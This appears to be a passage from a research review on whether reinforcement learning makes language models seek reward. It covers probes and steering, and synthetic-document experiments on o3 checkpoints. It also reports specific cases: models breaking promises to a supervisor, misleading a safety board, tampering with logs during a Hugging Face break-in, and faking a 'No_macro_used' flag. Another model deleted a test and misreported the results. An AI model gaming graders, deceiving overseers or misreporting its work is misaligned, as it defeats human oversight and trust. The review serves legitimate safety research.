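Across all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rank correlation between predicted and estimated errors was a modest 0.281, and it fell to 0.152 when the cutoff was 0.1 instead of 0.3. The probe was still useful for choosing between candidates. Xu and colleagues had three models write four candidates for each paragraph and kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for picking a candidate at random and 67.3% for asking the model how likely each candidate was to be correct. But code outside the model used the probe's predictions, so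 the result doesn't show that the model uses the same information when it works alone.

### Did RL put them there?

The list of models tested does not settle whether RL is needed to produce these features, although their names suggest that RL builds them. The Qwen models in the ablation and pruning experiments had gone through RL with a program checking their answers. The value probes also worked on Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 0.8B, but Xu and colleagues do not describe how the developers post-trained those models. If some of them learned only from imitation, rejection sampling or preference pairs, policy gradients could not be necessary.

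The paper's appendix has a more informative comparison. Xu and colleagues trained value probes on Qwen 2.5 7B before RL and on two models that other developers had made from it with different RL pipelines, and compared the top 1% of coordinates in each. The base model shared about 44% of its set with one RL model and 45% with the other, while the two RL models shared about 38% with each other. Chance would give 1%. If RL had created these coordinates, one would expect the two RL models to share more with each other than with the base model.

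The appendix reports only this overlap, not how accurately the probe predicted success in the base model. If a few coordinates had large activations before and after RL, and probes tended to select those, the overlap could occur even if the base model's activations did not predict success. The result counts against treating value neurons as a sign of RL, but other evidence is needed to show that models have such signals before RL.

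Some of the evidence comes from models that receive rewards in the prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B three simple RL tasks, which it could solve without any change to its weights. They analyzed its activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features. Some features closely matched temporal difference (TD) errors, although the model had only learned to predict the next token. Interventions on these features supported the view that the model uses them to compute TD errors and to estimate the reward each action will bring.

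Llama apparently learned to do this from ordinary text, whereas the recurrent networks that played bandits needed RL or demonstrations from a method that tracks rewards. Text contains many records of people trying things and reacting to the results, so a model can better predict what comes next if it tracks how well an attempt is going. A TD error inside a language model is therefore compatible with training purely by imitation.

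### Recognizing hard questions

Probes for success came before the search for value neurons. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic added an output to a language model to predict whether the model could answer a question. Later work probed models partway through a solution. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) splits a model's reasoning at each intermediate answer and trains a small probe on the hidden state there to predict whether that answer is right.

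A probe's training labels affect what it measures. If the labels record only whether the final answer was right, every step of a failed solution gets the same label, including the good steps before the mistake. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) also trains probes on the fraction of continuations from a given step that reach the right answer, which estimates the value at that step.

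A probe can also score well without any information about the current attempt. Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard, and a model solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. A probe that detects only whether a problem is easy would have an AUROC of 0.90, but given a successful and a failed attempt at the same problem, it could only guess which one succeeded.

This problem affects the probes that Xu and colleagues apply before the model starts writing. Across four models and two benchmarks, the probes' average AUROC was 0.67 at the pruning level that gave the best result. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for Qwen3.5 0.8B it beat the probe on both benchmarks. When the probe was applied at the end of the solution, its AUROC was mostly above 0.8 on another set of math problems, but it could still use the question's difficulty.

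*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates information about question difficulty from information about whether a particular attempt will succeed. Early in the reasoning, the hidden states add little to comparisons across questions once a baseline accounts for difficulty, but they still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. The same-question result is better evidence of success prediction because difficulty is the same for both attempts.

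Probes often predict a model's success more accurately than the model's verbalized confidence does. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, verbalized confidence had an average AUROC of only 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. A model can evidently contain information about its chances of success that its verbalized confidence doesn't reflect.

### Reading the feedback back out

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) looked for traces of the feedback itself. They used PPO to train three small models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with rewards from a list of words whose sentiment people had rated from −4 to 4. They then used a probe on the trained models to predict the ratings. Its predictions had the right sign for 76% to 92% of words, but their best rank correlation with the actual ratings was only 0.093 on a scale from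 −1 to 1.

The probes did far better on the simpler task of telling text that training favored from text it disfavored. For this task, Marks and colleagues trained further models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without using a separate reward model or sampling new responses. Some models learned to prefer helpful and harmless responses, and others learned to prefer toxic ones. Probes on these models were at least 99.8% accurate.

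These results don't show that fine-tuning put the information there, because Marks and colleagues didn't compare the fine-tuned models with the same models before fine-tuning. Their only baseline was a probe with random weights, used for the word ratings. A pretrained model can presumably already distinguish "loved" from "despised", and polite text from toxic text. Marks and colleagues also tested whether the film-review models used some of the features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the task. Zeroing these features lowered the average reward in two of the three models, in one case from 1.95 to 1.69, and left it unchanged in the third.

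### Confidence that changes behavior

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, provide stronger evidence that a model uses its estimate of success. With another model's help, they wrote 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and the user replies with +1 or −1. They then took the next paragraph after the assistant had discovered the criterion, and subtracted Qwen3-8B's average activation before the paragraph met the criterion from its average activation afterward. The resulting direction in activation space should represent the task going well.

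The direction generalized to other tasks. On competition math problems, activations along it were higher before the model expressed confidence in its answer and dropped just before it changed its approach. On 225 programming problems, they were generally higher for correct solutions than for corrupted ones, though bugs and syntax errors were harder to detect than shuffled lines.

Steering the model along the direction toward high value made it more likely to say that its answer was right and less likely to backtrack, and its programs had fewer comments. Steering it the other way made it backtrack more and explain at greater length. One would expect such effects from an estimate of success, and they are more specific than a collapse in accuracy.

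Jiang and colleagues also tested how training changes the estimate by using DPO to train 50 models to pick one particular word from short lists. The preferred word had the highest value among the options in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% afterwards. When asked to use their preferred word in variable names, these models wrote programs with fewer comments, as models steered toward high value had done, so a rewarded habit can make a model more confident in unrelated work.

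DPO trains on fixed preference pairs, so none of this required a policy gradient. Supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation, also raised the internal value within the domain of its training data. A higher value after training therefore doesn't show that a model has learned about reward.

The direction also does not behave like a desire for high value. When Jiang and colleagues raised the value of one option in the user's prompt, the model did not pick that option more often. They conclude that the direction reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable it finds a word. A reward-seeking model would also have to choose options because it expects them to be rewarded.

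### Recovering a reward from a policy

Instead of probing activations, one can try to calculate a reward from a policy's probabilities by inverting the formula for the KL-penalized optimum:

r(a) = β log[π(a)/π₀(a)] + constant.

DPO uses this formula to adjust the policy so that, for each pair of responses, the right-hand side is larger for the preferred response than for the rejected one. This expression is called the policy's implicit reward, but the name doesn't establish that the trained model contains a reward function.

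The coding model with three approaches shows why this doesn't follow. It used them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 before training, and 0.412, 0.294 and 0.294 after one round of perfect reweighting. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probabilities are −0.531, 0.386 and 1.079. The second exceeds the first by 0.916, or ln 2.5, and the third exceeds the second by 0.693, or ln 2. The rewards were 0.2, 0.5 and 1, so these differences recover the reward ratios exactly. Yet the policy is only a table of three probabilities, with no activations that could represent a reward, and the calculation needs the old table as well as the new one.

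The formula also gives an implicit reward when there was none to learn. In the coin-toss example, the model's use of one approach drifted by chance from 70% to 80%, while its use of the other fell from 30% to 20%. The formula gives the first approach an implicit reward advantage of ln(12/7), as though it had earned about 1.7 times as much reward as the second. Any change in a policy has an implicit reward in this sense, whether it comes from RL, imitation or noise.

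An implicit reward may also be a poor guide to the real one. Xu and colleagues included it in their search experiment, scoring each candidate paragraph by how much more likely it was under the RL-trained model than under the original. Its average accuracy was 63.5%, slightly worse than picking at random.

Xu and colleagues motivate their search for value neurons with a related formula from an idealized form of RL that also rewards randomness:

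log π(a | s) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)]/τ,

where Q is the expected reward after an action, V is the value, both adjusted for the bonus for randomness, and τ is a constant. They present it as an intuition for why a capable policy might encode value, not as a proof. It fixes only the difference between Q and V. If every action becomes 0.5 more promising, both rise by 0.5 and the probabilities stay the same. An ideal policy could therefore choose the same next token in a nearly finished solution and in a hopeless one, with nothing in its probabilities to distinguish them. Success prediction is information beyond what the formula requires.

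Inverse RL generalizes this kind of calculation by searching for a reward function under which the observed behavior would be nearly optimal. Researchers have applied it to language models to infer the objectives implicit in training on human feedback. The inferred reward function can usefully summarize what a model tends to do, and can reveal that this differs from what the developers wanted. But many reward functions usually fit the same behavior, and the method doesn't show how the model produces it. Given only behavior on the training tasks, inverse RL would assign the same reward to the two networks described earlier, even though one has a fixed preference among the three approaches and the other estimates which will pass.

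### Information that a model does not use

A probe uses the network's internal activations, so in principle it can distinguish those two cases. But it may decode information that the model does not act on, like the critic's predictions in CoinRun. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself, which is possible even with an untrained recurrent network.

Researchers reduce the risk by keeping probes simple. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations, so it is less able to compute the answer itself. Researchers also have to avoid splitting related data between training and test sets. Hidden states from a single solution resemble one another, so a probe trained on some of them may recognize the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this by testing each probe only on questions absent from its training data.

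The same paper labels hidden states using a causal test. It takes a hidden state from a run in which the model reasons step by step, inserts it into a run in which the model answers directly, and records whether the right answer appears. This happened for an average of 17% of the states in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The probe then learns to predict which states have this effect, whereas ordinary correctness probes predict only whether the model's later answer is correct.

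Steering can also mislead, because a direction may control behavior when researchers steer with it even though the model hardly relies on it otherwise. To test that reliance, researchers can remove the direction and see what the model can no longer do. A 2026 maze experiment applied both steering and removal to one model before and after RL.

### One model before and after RL

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, had language models navigate mazes written as text. At a fixed point in each maze, a wind carries the agent to a tile that adds 15 points or to one that subtracts 15. In some runs, the model receives a message about this outcome three steps ahead. They found a direction in the activations that separates good outcomes from bad ones, and compared its role in the small model Qwen3-4B before and after RL on mazes.

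| Measurement | Before maze RL | After maze RL |
|---|---|---|
| Direction's share of a regression's power to predict the remaining reward | 3.3% | 37.6% |
| Reduction in the announcement's effect on actions when the direction is removed at three layers | 1.8% | 19.3% |

Before RL, pushing activations along the direction changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while random directions of the same size changed at most 1%. But removing the direction barely changed the difference between the model's reactions to good and bad announcements, so its normal response hardly depended on the direction. After RL, the direction predicted future reward much better and the model relied on it more.

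This is the clearest sign among these studies that RL strengthened both an estimate of reward and the estimate's influence on behavior. But the main comparison rests on a single training run. In a second run with a smaller batch size and a different schedule, the direction's share of predictive power reached only 8.8%. The "before" measurement was also taken after instruction training, so it predates only the maze training.

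Li and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects how the model came to know an outcome as well as the outcome itself, so it is not a pure measure of value. After the wind had struck, the direction's reading still depended on whether the model had received an advance announcement, even when both versions of the model then read the same score. Swapping good and bad announcements in the transcript reversed the average reading before RL and still changed it considerably afterwards.

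In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained several language models to navigate a maze using symbols with no obvious emotional meaning, then extracted one vector for rewarded paths and another for punished ones. They use "functional welfare" to mean an estimate of how well things are going relative to the system's goals, and they make no claim about experience. Steering with the punishment vector led models to backtrack, refuse and express uncertainty on unrelated tasks, and steering with the reward vector had the opposite effects.

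RL made the two vectors more directly opposed. In Li and colleagues' reproduction, the lowest cosine similarity between them fell from −0.573 before training to −0.948 after (−1 means exactly opposite directions). *functional-wellbeing*, an outside replication by Africa, also found that the vectors rotate into opposition as the model learns.

Yet Han and colleagues found that the steering effects also appear in models without maze training. They argue that RL attaches the maze's outcomes to a representation the model already has. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) similarly finds that three directions it uses to analyze reward hacking hardly change during RL, even when the model can hack its tests. Their cosine similarities to the original directions are at least 0.99. Reuse of existing representations would explain why a probe can find success prediction in a base model while RL still changes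 what that prediction responds to and how much it affects the model's behavior.

### The imitation-trained twin

Comparing one model before and after RL cannot show whether RL was necessary for the change. The model also became better at the task, and a better model may predict its own results more accurately however it learned. To separate these effects, researchers need to compare it with a copy of the same starting model trained to similar performance by imitation alone.

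Han and colleagues come closest to this comparison. The effects of their vectors largely persisted when they replaced RL with supervised fine-tuning, so neither a reward signal nor a policy gradient appears to be essential for this axis. But Li and colleagues' main finding, that the model depended more on the direction after RL, has no matching result from an imitation-trained model. If fine-tuning on the RL model's successful rollouts produced the same increase in dependence, the increase would be a result of learning the task. If it appeared only after RL, it would be the best candidate so far for something that RL adds to a model's success prediction and imitation does not.

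Such a comparison should use the same inputs for both models. If each model wrote its own solutions, a probe might respond to differences between the solutions instead of differences in how the models assess them. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) avoids this by showing every checkpoint of an RL run the same tasks and candidate solutions, so changes in the probe's scores come from the model.

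The solutions should also include cases where correctness and reward differ. Suppose a programming task has one faulty test, and both models are given a correct program that fails it and a hardcoded program that passes. An estimate of correctness should be higher for the correct program, and an estimate of reward higher for the hardcoded one, provided the model can detect that the test is faulty. If the probe's estimate were higher for the hardcoded program only in the RL-trained model, and removing that signal made the model less likely to write such programs, RL would have taught it to use an estimate of reward distinct from correctness. Math problems with reliable answer checkers can't provide this evidence, however accurate the probe, because the correct answers are also the rewarded ones.

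## Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

A faulty test makes the correct answer differ from the rewarded one in a single task. To find out whether a model seeks reward in general, researchers have to make what the grader rewards differ from what users and developers want, and see which the model follows.

### Two models that write the same code

Suppose one coding model writes the programs it thinks its developers want, and another writes the programs it thinks the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both models write the same programs and get the same scores. Training on more varied tasks may not separate them either, because the second model still gets full reward if it predicts the grader correctly.

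The models would behave differently if they came to believe that the grader and the developers disagreed. Højmark and colleagues therefore measure reward-seeking as the causal effect of a model's beliefs about the grader on its behavior. The easiest way to create such a belief is to state it in the prompt, but capable models often recognize this as a test. In one trial, a model chose the user's preference because it expected graders to reward that choice, which looks the same from the outside as caring about the user. Another model treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership.

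### Beliefs from invented documents

Højmark and colleagues instead use synthetic document fine-tuning. They train the model on invented news articles, company memos, academic papers and other documents from a fictional world in which the belief is true. The model learns to predict the text, as in pretraining, and tends to treat the claims as fact. Each belief takes about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens.

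The beliefs concern three choices in Python that have no right answer. A program can build a list with a list comprehension (a compact expression) or a for-loop, put text in double or single quotes, and catch errors or fail at once. In the documents, four parties have preferences about these choices: the grader that scores code in OpenAI's RL, the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and the European Union. The EU's preference comes from a fictional law that should matter little to a coding model, so it serves as a control. No document shows an AI model acting on anyone's preference, because the model being trained might then just imitate that behavior.

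At first, the researchers taught each model only one party's preference. This failed because behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. For example, they gave a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership documents about an EU regulation that favored list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and started writing comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*. A model that doesn't pursue reward could make a similar inference, since a grader's preference for comprehensions is some evidence that users like them too.

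One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single quotes. A second copy learns the reverse. If the first copy uses double quotes more often than the second, the grader's preference influences the model more than the users' preference does.

### The gap between the two copies

The measure is the difference in log-odds between the copies:

Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit p = ln[p/(1 − p)].

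R₁ is how often a style appears when the grader prefers it and the other party prefers the alternative, and R₂ is how often it appears when the preferences are reversed. Suppose the first copy uses double quotes in 80% of its programs and the second in 40%. The odds are 4 to 1 and 2 to 3, a ratio of 6, so Δ = ln 6 ≈ 1.79. A negative Δ would mean the users had more influence than the grader.

Log-odds are useful when a model already uses one style nearly all the time. A rise from 96% to 99% is only three percentage points, but it changes the log-odds as much as a rise from 50% to about 80%.

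A simple model shows what Δ can and can't measure. Let b be the log-odds of double quotes before the model sees any documents. Suppose that a belief about the grader shifts the log-odds by g toward the grader's preference, and a belief about users shifts them by u toward theirs. The first copy ends up at b + g − u and the second at b − g + u, so

Δ = 2(g − u).

The model's original tendency cancels out of Δ, but Δ is zero both when neither party influences the model and when both influence it equally. It measures only the relative influence of the two parties in the documents. An untested party, such as OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, could matter more than either.

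### Models trained to please one party

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues needed models already known to favor a particular party. They made three by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it tasks whose files recorded the conflicting preferences of users, the grader and the leadership, and instructed it to serve one of the three. They kept the rollouts whose final action matched that party's preference and had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the party appeared to be its own goal. They then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten rollouts, with the instruction removed.

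On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three models. The model trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users preferred loops than in the reverse case. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader's preferences on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader's preferences. Training shifted the model toward users on all four sets, but a few thousand examples may not have displaced the original tendency, so the method's results on those three sets may be correct.

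This training used filtering followed by imitation, with no RL, and closely resembled Turner's recipe for deliberately training a model to prioritize reward. Although the training tasks did not involve the three coding styles, the grader-pleasing model later changed its style to match whatever the new documents attributed to the grader. Imitation can therefore teach a model to follow its beliefs about a grader, including beliefs it acquires later. But the instruction and the rewritten reasoning added references to the grader to the samples, so filtering ordinary rollouts by their test results might not have the same effect.

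### Four checkpoints of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints from an RL run that trained o3 for capabilities, before any safety training. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties, every style and both directions. They measured coding style on 14 sets of tasks. Ten of these sets involve a moral conflict, such as whether to disable an oversight monitor, but the researchers counted only the style of the code.

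On average, the checkpoints sided with the grader against each of the other parties, and this gap tended to grow during training. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The estimated probability that the average gap grew between the first and last checkpoints was 1.000, after rounding, for every pair that included the grader, and between 0.62 and 0.98 for the other pairs.

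The results are less uniform across individual sets of tasks. On five of the 14 sets, including the short Python tasks, the probability of growth was at least 0.99 for every pair that includes the grader. On a set that combines coding with ethical dilemmas, the probability that the grader gained on users was 0.17. These probabilities account only for uncertainty from the limited number of programs in each measurement, not for differences between repeated fine-tunes or between RL runs. Differences between fine-tunes were small when the researchers tested one case on a smaller model. All four checkpoints come from a single RL run, so another run could produce a different trend.

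### A promise to a supervisor

Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment using honesty in their place. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. They then gave the model a coding task that required a restricted editing tool. To get the access it needed, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use that tool.

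| Checkpoint | Broken promises, grader rewards completion | Broken promises, grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.21 |

Changing the model's belief multiplied the odds that it broke the promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. A model that followed its developers would have shown the opposite pattern. In the right-hand condition, the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished, but the late checkpoint was honest anyway.

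The late checkpoint already broke its promise most of the time before it saw any documents. After seeing documents about a grader that rewards completion, it did so 87% of the time, close to its original rate. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty largely stopped it. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after either set of documents than before, perhaps because both sets made honesty more prominent.

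In one rollout the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule about honesty. It considered admitting that it could not finish, but reasoned that the unit tests would then fail, so it made the promise and used the tool anyway. The pattern also appeared in a second evaluation, which pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports. The gap there was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

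### Better memory or more reward-seeking

Later checkpoints might show a larger gap because they use the documents more. When Højmark and colleagues asked directly, every checkpoint could report what the documents had taught it. But during tasks, the late checkpoint mentioned this information more often, even when comparing reasoning of similar length. Among the longest reasoning traces for the ten added sets, the share that mentioned it rose from about 1% to 11%.

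The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only rollouts that recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap still grew for every pair that included the grader, with a probability of at least 0.997. This check had little data from the start of training because it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's rollouts on each of the ten added sets. The gap also grew when they compared raw percentages instead of log-odds, and when they compared reasoning of similar length.

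The flat gaps between the other parties are a weaker control than they seem. Suppose that at an early checkpoint the grader's influence is 0.6, the users' is 0.2 and the leadership's is 0.15, giving a gap of 0.8 between grader and users and 0.1 between users and leadership. If a later checkpoint acted on every belief three times as strongly, the gaps would be 2.4 and 0.3. On a graph, the first would rise steeply and the second would look nearly flat, even though training had increased every party's influence by the same factor. A better control would be two other parties with a large gap between them at the start, because a general increase would visibly widen it.

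Even if this explanation is right, the late model follows the grader more strongly than the early one did. RL may have strengthened the grader's influence in particular, as the selection arguments predict, or it may have made the model act more on all its beliefs about what others want.

### RL that rewards cheating

Redwood Research supplied two more models, which it had made by training gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with RL on coding tasks. The training rewarded passing unit tests without checking how the models passed them, and both learned to edit the test files.

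Højmark and colleagues gave these models the same documents about coding style. The average shift toward the grader's preference on list comprehensions in short Python tasks was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. This smaller increase fits Redwood's impression that Kimi K2.5 became reward-seeking more slowly.

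The documents never mention editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain why a model changes how it builds lists. RL on these tasks apparently strengthened something more general. But the experiment compares each cheating model only with its original version. A third version, trained by RL on tests it could not cheat on, would show whether rewarding cheating caused the change or any RL on coding tasks would have.

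### Whether weighted imitation would be enough

The models in these experiments had different kinds of training before they saw the documents.

| Models | Earlier training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please one party | Filtering and imitation, without RL | Each mostly follows its party |
| Redwood's two cheating models | RL with unit tests as the grader | Beliefs about the grader matter more than in the original models |
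| o3 checkpoints | RL for capabilities | Beliefs about the grader matter more as training continues |

Højmark and colleagues do not name the algorithm behind either kind of RL, and they did not test any model trained by expert iteration on ordinary tasks. Their results therefore don't show that reward-seeking requires a policy gradient. The first row shows that imitation is enough when the samples already contain reasoning about the grader. In ordinary training, the model itself would have to produce such reasoning, which would then have to become more common because it earned reward.

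Researchers could directly test whether the result depends on policy gradients by training two copies of gpt-oss-120b in Redwood's environments, one by expert iteration and one by GRPO. They would train until both copies edited the tests equally often, then give both the contrasting documents. If the expert-iteration copy also shifted by about 86 points, nothing specific to policy gradients would be needed to explain the result. If its shift stayed near 33 points, negative weights or more frequently refreshed samples would become plausible causes.

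### What the model writes about its grader

The o3 checkpoints also wrote about graders as they worked, which is a form of metagaming. This reasoning depended on what was at stake. In one evaluation described by OpenAI, the model learns that scoring above a threshold will prevent its deployment. Its reasoning about being evaluated became more frequent over training in this version, but not in a version where scoring *below* the threshold would prevent deployment. If the model had developed a habit of mentioning evaluations regardless of context, the reasoning would have become more frequent in both.

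More reasoning about reward did not always change what the model did. In another evaluation, the model fills in a private survey about its wish for power and then has to give a safety board a copy. It considered more and more possibilities for what the environment rewarded, but it misled the board about as often at the end as at the start.

The language also became harder to follow. The checkpoints increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight outside the scenario, and OpenAI's researchers noticed this only by reading extensively. They found no sign of a villainous persona like those other researchers have produced by training models on harmful examples.

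Safety training had mixed effects on metagaming. On an impossible coding task, the metagaming rate fell only from 62.1% at the late checkpoint to 58.3% in the released o3. In the falsified-reports evaluation, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the evaluation where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Where metagaming fell, OpenAI could not yet tell whether o3 had stopped reasoning about oversight or had only stopped writing it down.

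The researchers also built a toy environment to separate what a user requests from what a grader rewards. In the version Højmark and colleagues describe, a user asks for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata describes a grader that rewards even ones. A late o3 checkpoint answered 4. In follow-up tests, the late checkpoint followed such hints more often than the early checkpoint or the released model. It also decoded a hint written in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. It still followed some hints when the prompt called this misaligned or warned that people would review its reasoning if it did so. In some of those cases, it reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

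These tests are easy to vary, but the hint is in the prompt, so a model can treat it as part of the task. The explicit prohibitions make this less likely. The invented documents avoid the problem because the prompt contains no hint.

Reading a model's reasoning also misses some cases of reward-seeking. In Højmark and colleagues' evaluations designed to elicit such behavior, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of rollouts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so at least 7% of rollouts had the action without the reasoning. Anthropic has found signs of similar unstated awareness in the activations of Claude models.

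### Why agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated their behavior with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. According to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, on the website noze, METR reconstructed the agents' motive as wanting to understand how the scoring program worked.

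This motive fits reward-seeking better than a wish for the answers. The agents already had a way to cheat but did not know what the grader would accept. Trying to learn more about a grader makes sense if an agent's beliefs about the grader guide what it does next.

The incident is still weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because nobody compared these agents with copies that believed the score didn't matter. The agents may also have wanted a good score as a way to complete the assignment. The records are not fully reliable either, since noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

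### What a mention of reward can mean

Turner distinguishes four possible explanations for a model writing that a certain step will get it a higher reward. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may be repeating a pattern from text in which AIs talk about reward. It may want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

The experiments with contrasting beliefs count against the first explanation for the late o3 checkpoint. If reward meant only doing the job well, a grader's preference about quotation marks should not outweigh the users' preference. The experiments are less useful against the second explanation, because a model that learned from stories to act like a reward-seeking AI would also follow the grader. By this definition, that model would be a reward-seeker regardless of where the behavior came from.

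A model's stated reason may not be what drives its behavior. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained versions of gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that forbids helping with serious harm. They then used RL to reward these versions and the original model for answering harmful requests written as math problems. By the end of training, all the models answered such requests at about the same rate. But the models with a constitution argued before 92% of their harmful answers that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. The reward encouraged the same behavior in all the models, while the earlier training affected how they justified it. Reasoning about a grader could likewise be a justification for what a model would have done anyway, which is why the experiments in this section change the model's belief about the grader and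 observe its behavior.

No experiment has yet separated the last two explanations, reward as a means and reward as an end. OpenAI warns that metagaming may be hard to classify definitively as one or the other. Mallen and Shlegeris's honest tests could separate them in principle, but the late o3 checkpoint responds to almost any question about reward with long speculation about what the questioner really wants.

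One reader argued that the toy environment rules out a hidden long-term aim, because a model with such an aim would not expose itself over an odd number. One of the researchers replied that this checkpoint had not yet had safety training, so it had little reason to expect consequences for such behavior. Minor misbehavior also rarely delays a model's release. The researcher doubted that this checkpoint could pursue a long-term aim in secret, but the toy environment can't confirm that judgment about its abilities.

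Another critic accepts that models adapt to what they believe graders want, but doubts that this explains the faults people see in everyday use. Some models keep overstating how well their work has gone, even after the user objects and the model agrees that it should stop. This looks more like a habit left over from training than a flexible attempt to please. A model could have both the habit and a tendency to seek reward, since reward-seeking can vary with the kind of input. Contrasting documents could also help test this explanation. If a model overstated its results just as often after learning that graders penalize overstatement and users enjoy it as after learning the reverse, habit would be the better explanation.

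## Grader representations in Anthropic's training runs

OpenAI's researchers could track how often o3 considered its graders because its checkpoints wrote about them. Anthropic's Claude models rarely write about their graders, so in 2026 Anthropic began to look for the same kind of reasoning in the models' activations. It published the results in the system cards that accompany its new models. For one model, the researchers also suppressed the grader representation and measured how behavior changed.

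### From an activation to a sentence

A probe for expected success returns a single number, but researchers studying graders also want to know what the model represents about the grader, such as what it checks. Anthropic uses a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for this. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code from which it can rebuild the input, and in an NLA the code is text. Its activation verbalizer takes the activations at a single token and writes a short description, such as "grading will check this". Another AI, usually a Claude model, then judges whether the description concerns a grader.

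The verbalizer can write an inaccurate description, and the judge can misread what it wrote. Anthropic warns that NLAs can hallucinate. Even an accurate description shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

### A false variable and a deleted test

The first examples came from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a small group of partners in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes a training episode in which the task forbade macros, Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable called No_macro_used to True, which nothing else in the script used. The model's output never mentioned a grader, but the verbalizer described the activations at that line as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

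In another episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that deleting a file is not modifying it. It then reported that all five tests passed, without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, and one described a worry about being penalized for deleting tests. This is less surprising than the first case, because the prompt stated that most of the model's reward would come from making the failing tests pass.

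Anthropic looked for confirmation with sparse autoencoders and found an active feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders, possibly because the autoencoders were too small to have learned one. The researchers did not test whether the representation influenced the model's actions, so the model might have set the false variable out of habit while its activations also represented the fact that such variables can fool a checker.

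### Counting episodes in Opus 4.8

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, gives the first rates for speculation about graders. Other Claude models summarized several hundred thousand transcripts from Opus 4.8's RL training and flagged worrying ones. In about 0.1% of episodes, the model speculated in writing about how to satisfy a grader in ways the task didn't intend. Sometimes it inferred the scoring formula by comparing candidate answers with a baseline score stated in the task, then optimized for that formula.

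Some of the prompts that led to such speculation gave no clear sign of grading. In one, the user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed, according to the computer's clock. The model guessed that the grader's computer might have a different date, rather than asking the user about it. These cases came from early in training, and Anthropic saw no clear ones in the final model.

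To find what the model did not write down, the researchers sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across RL and ran the verbalizer on fifty random tokens from the model's turns in each. About 5% of episodes showed awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned. A second classifier flagged 0.5% of all sampled episodes for *exploitative* awareness, Anthropic's term for cases where the model adapts its behavior to game the grader. The 0.5% includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading.

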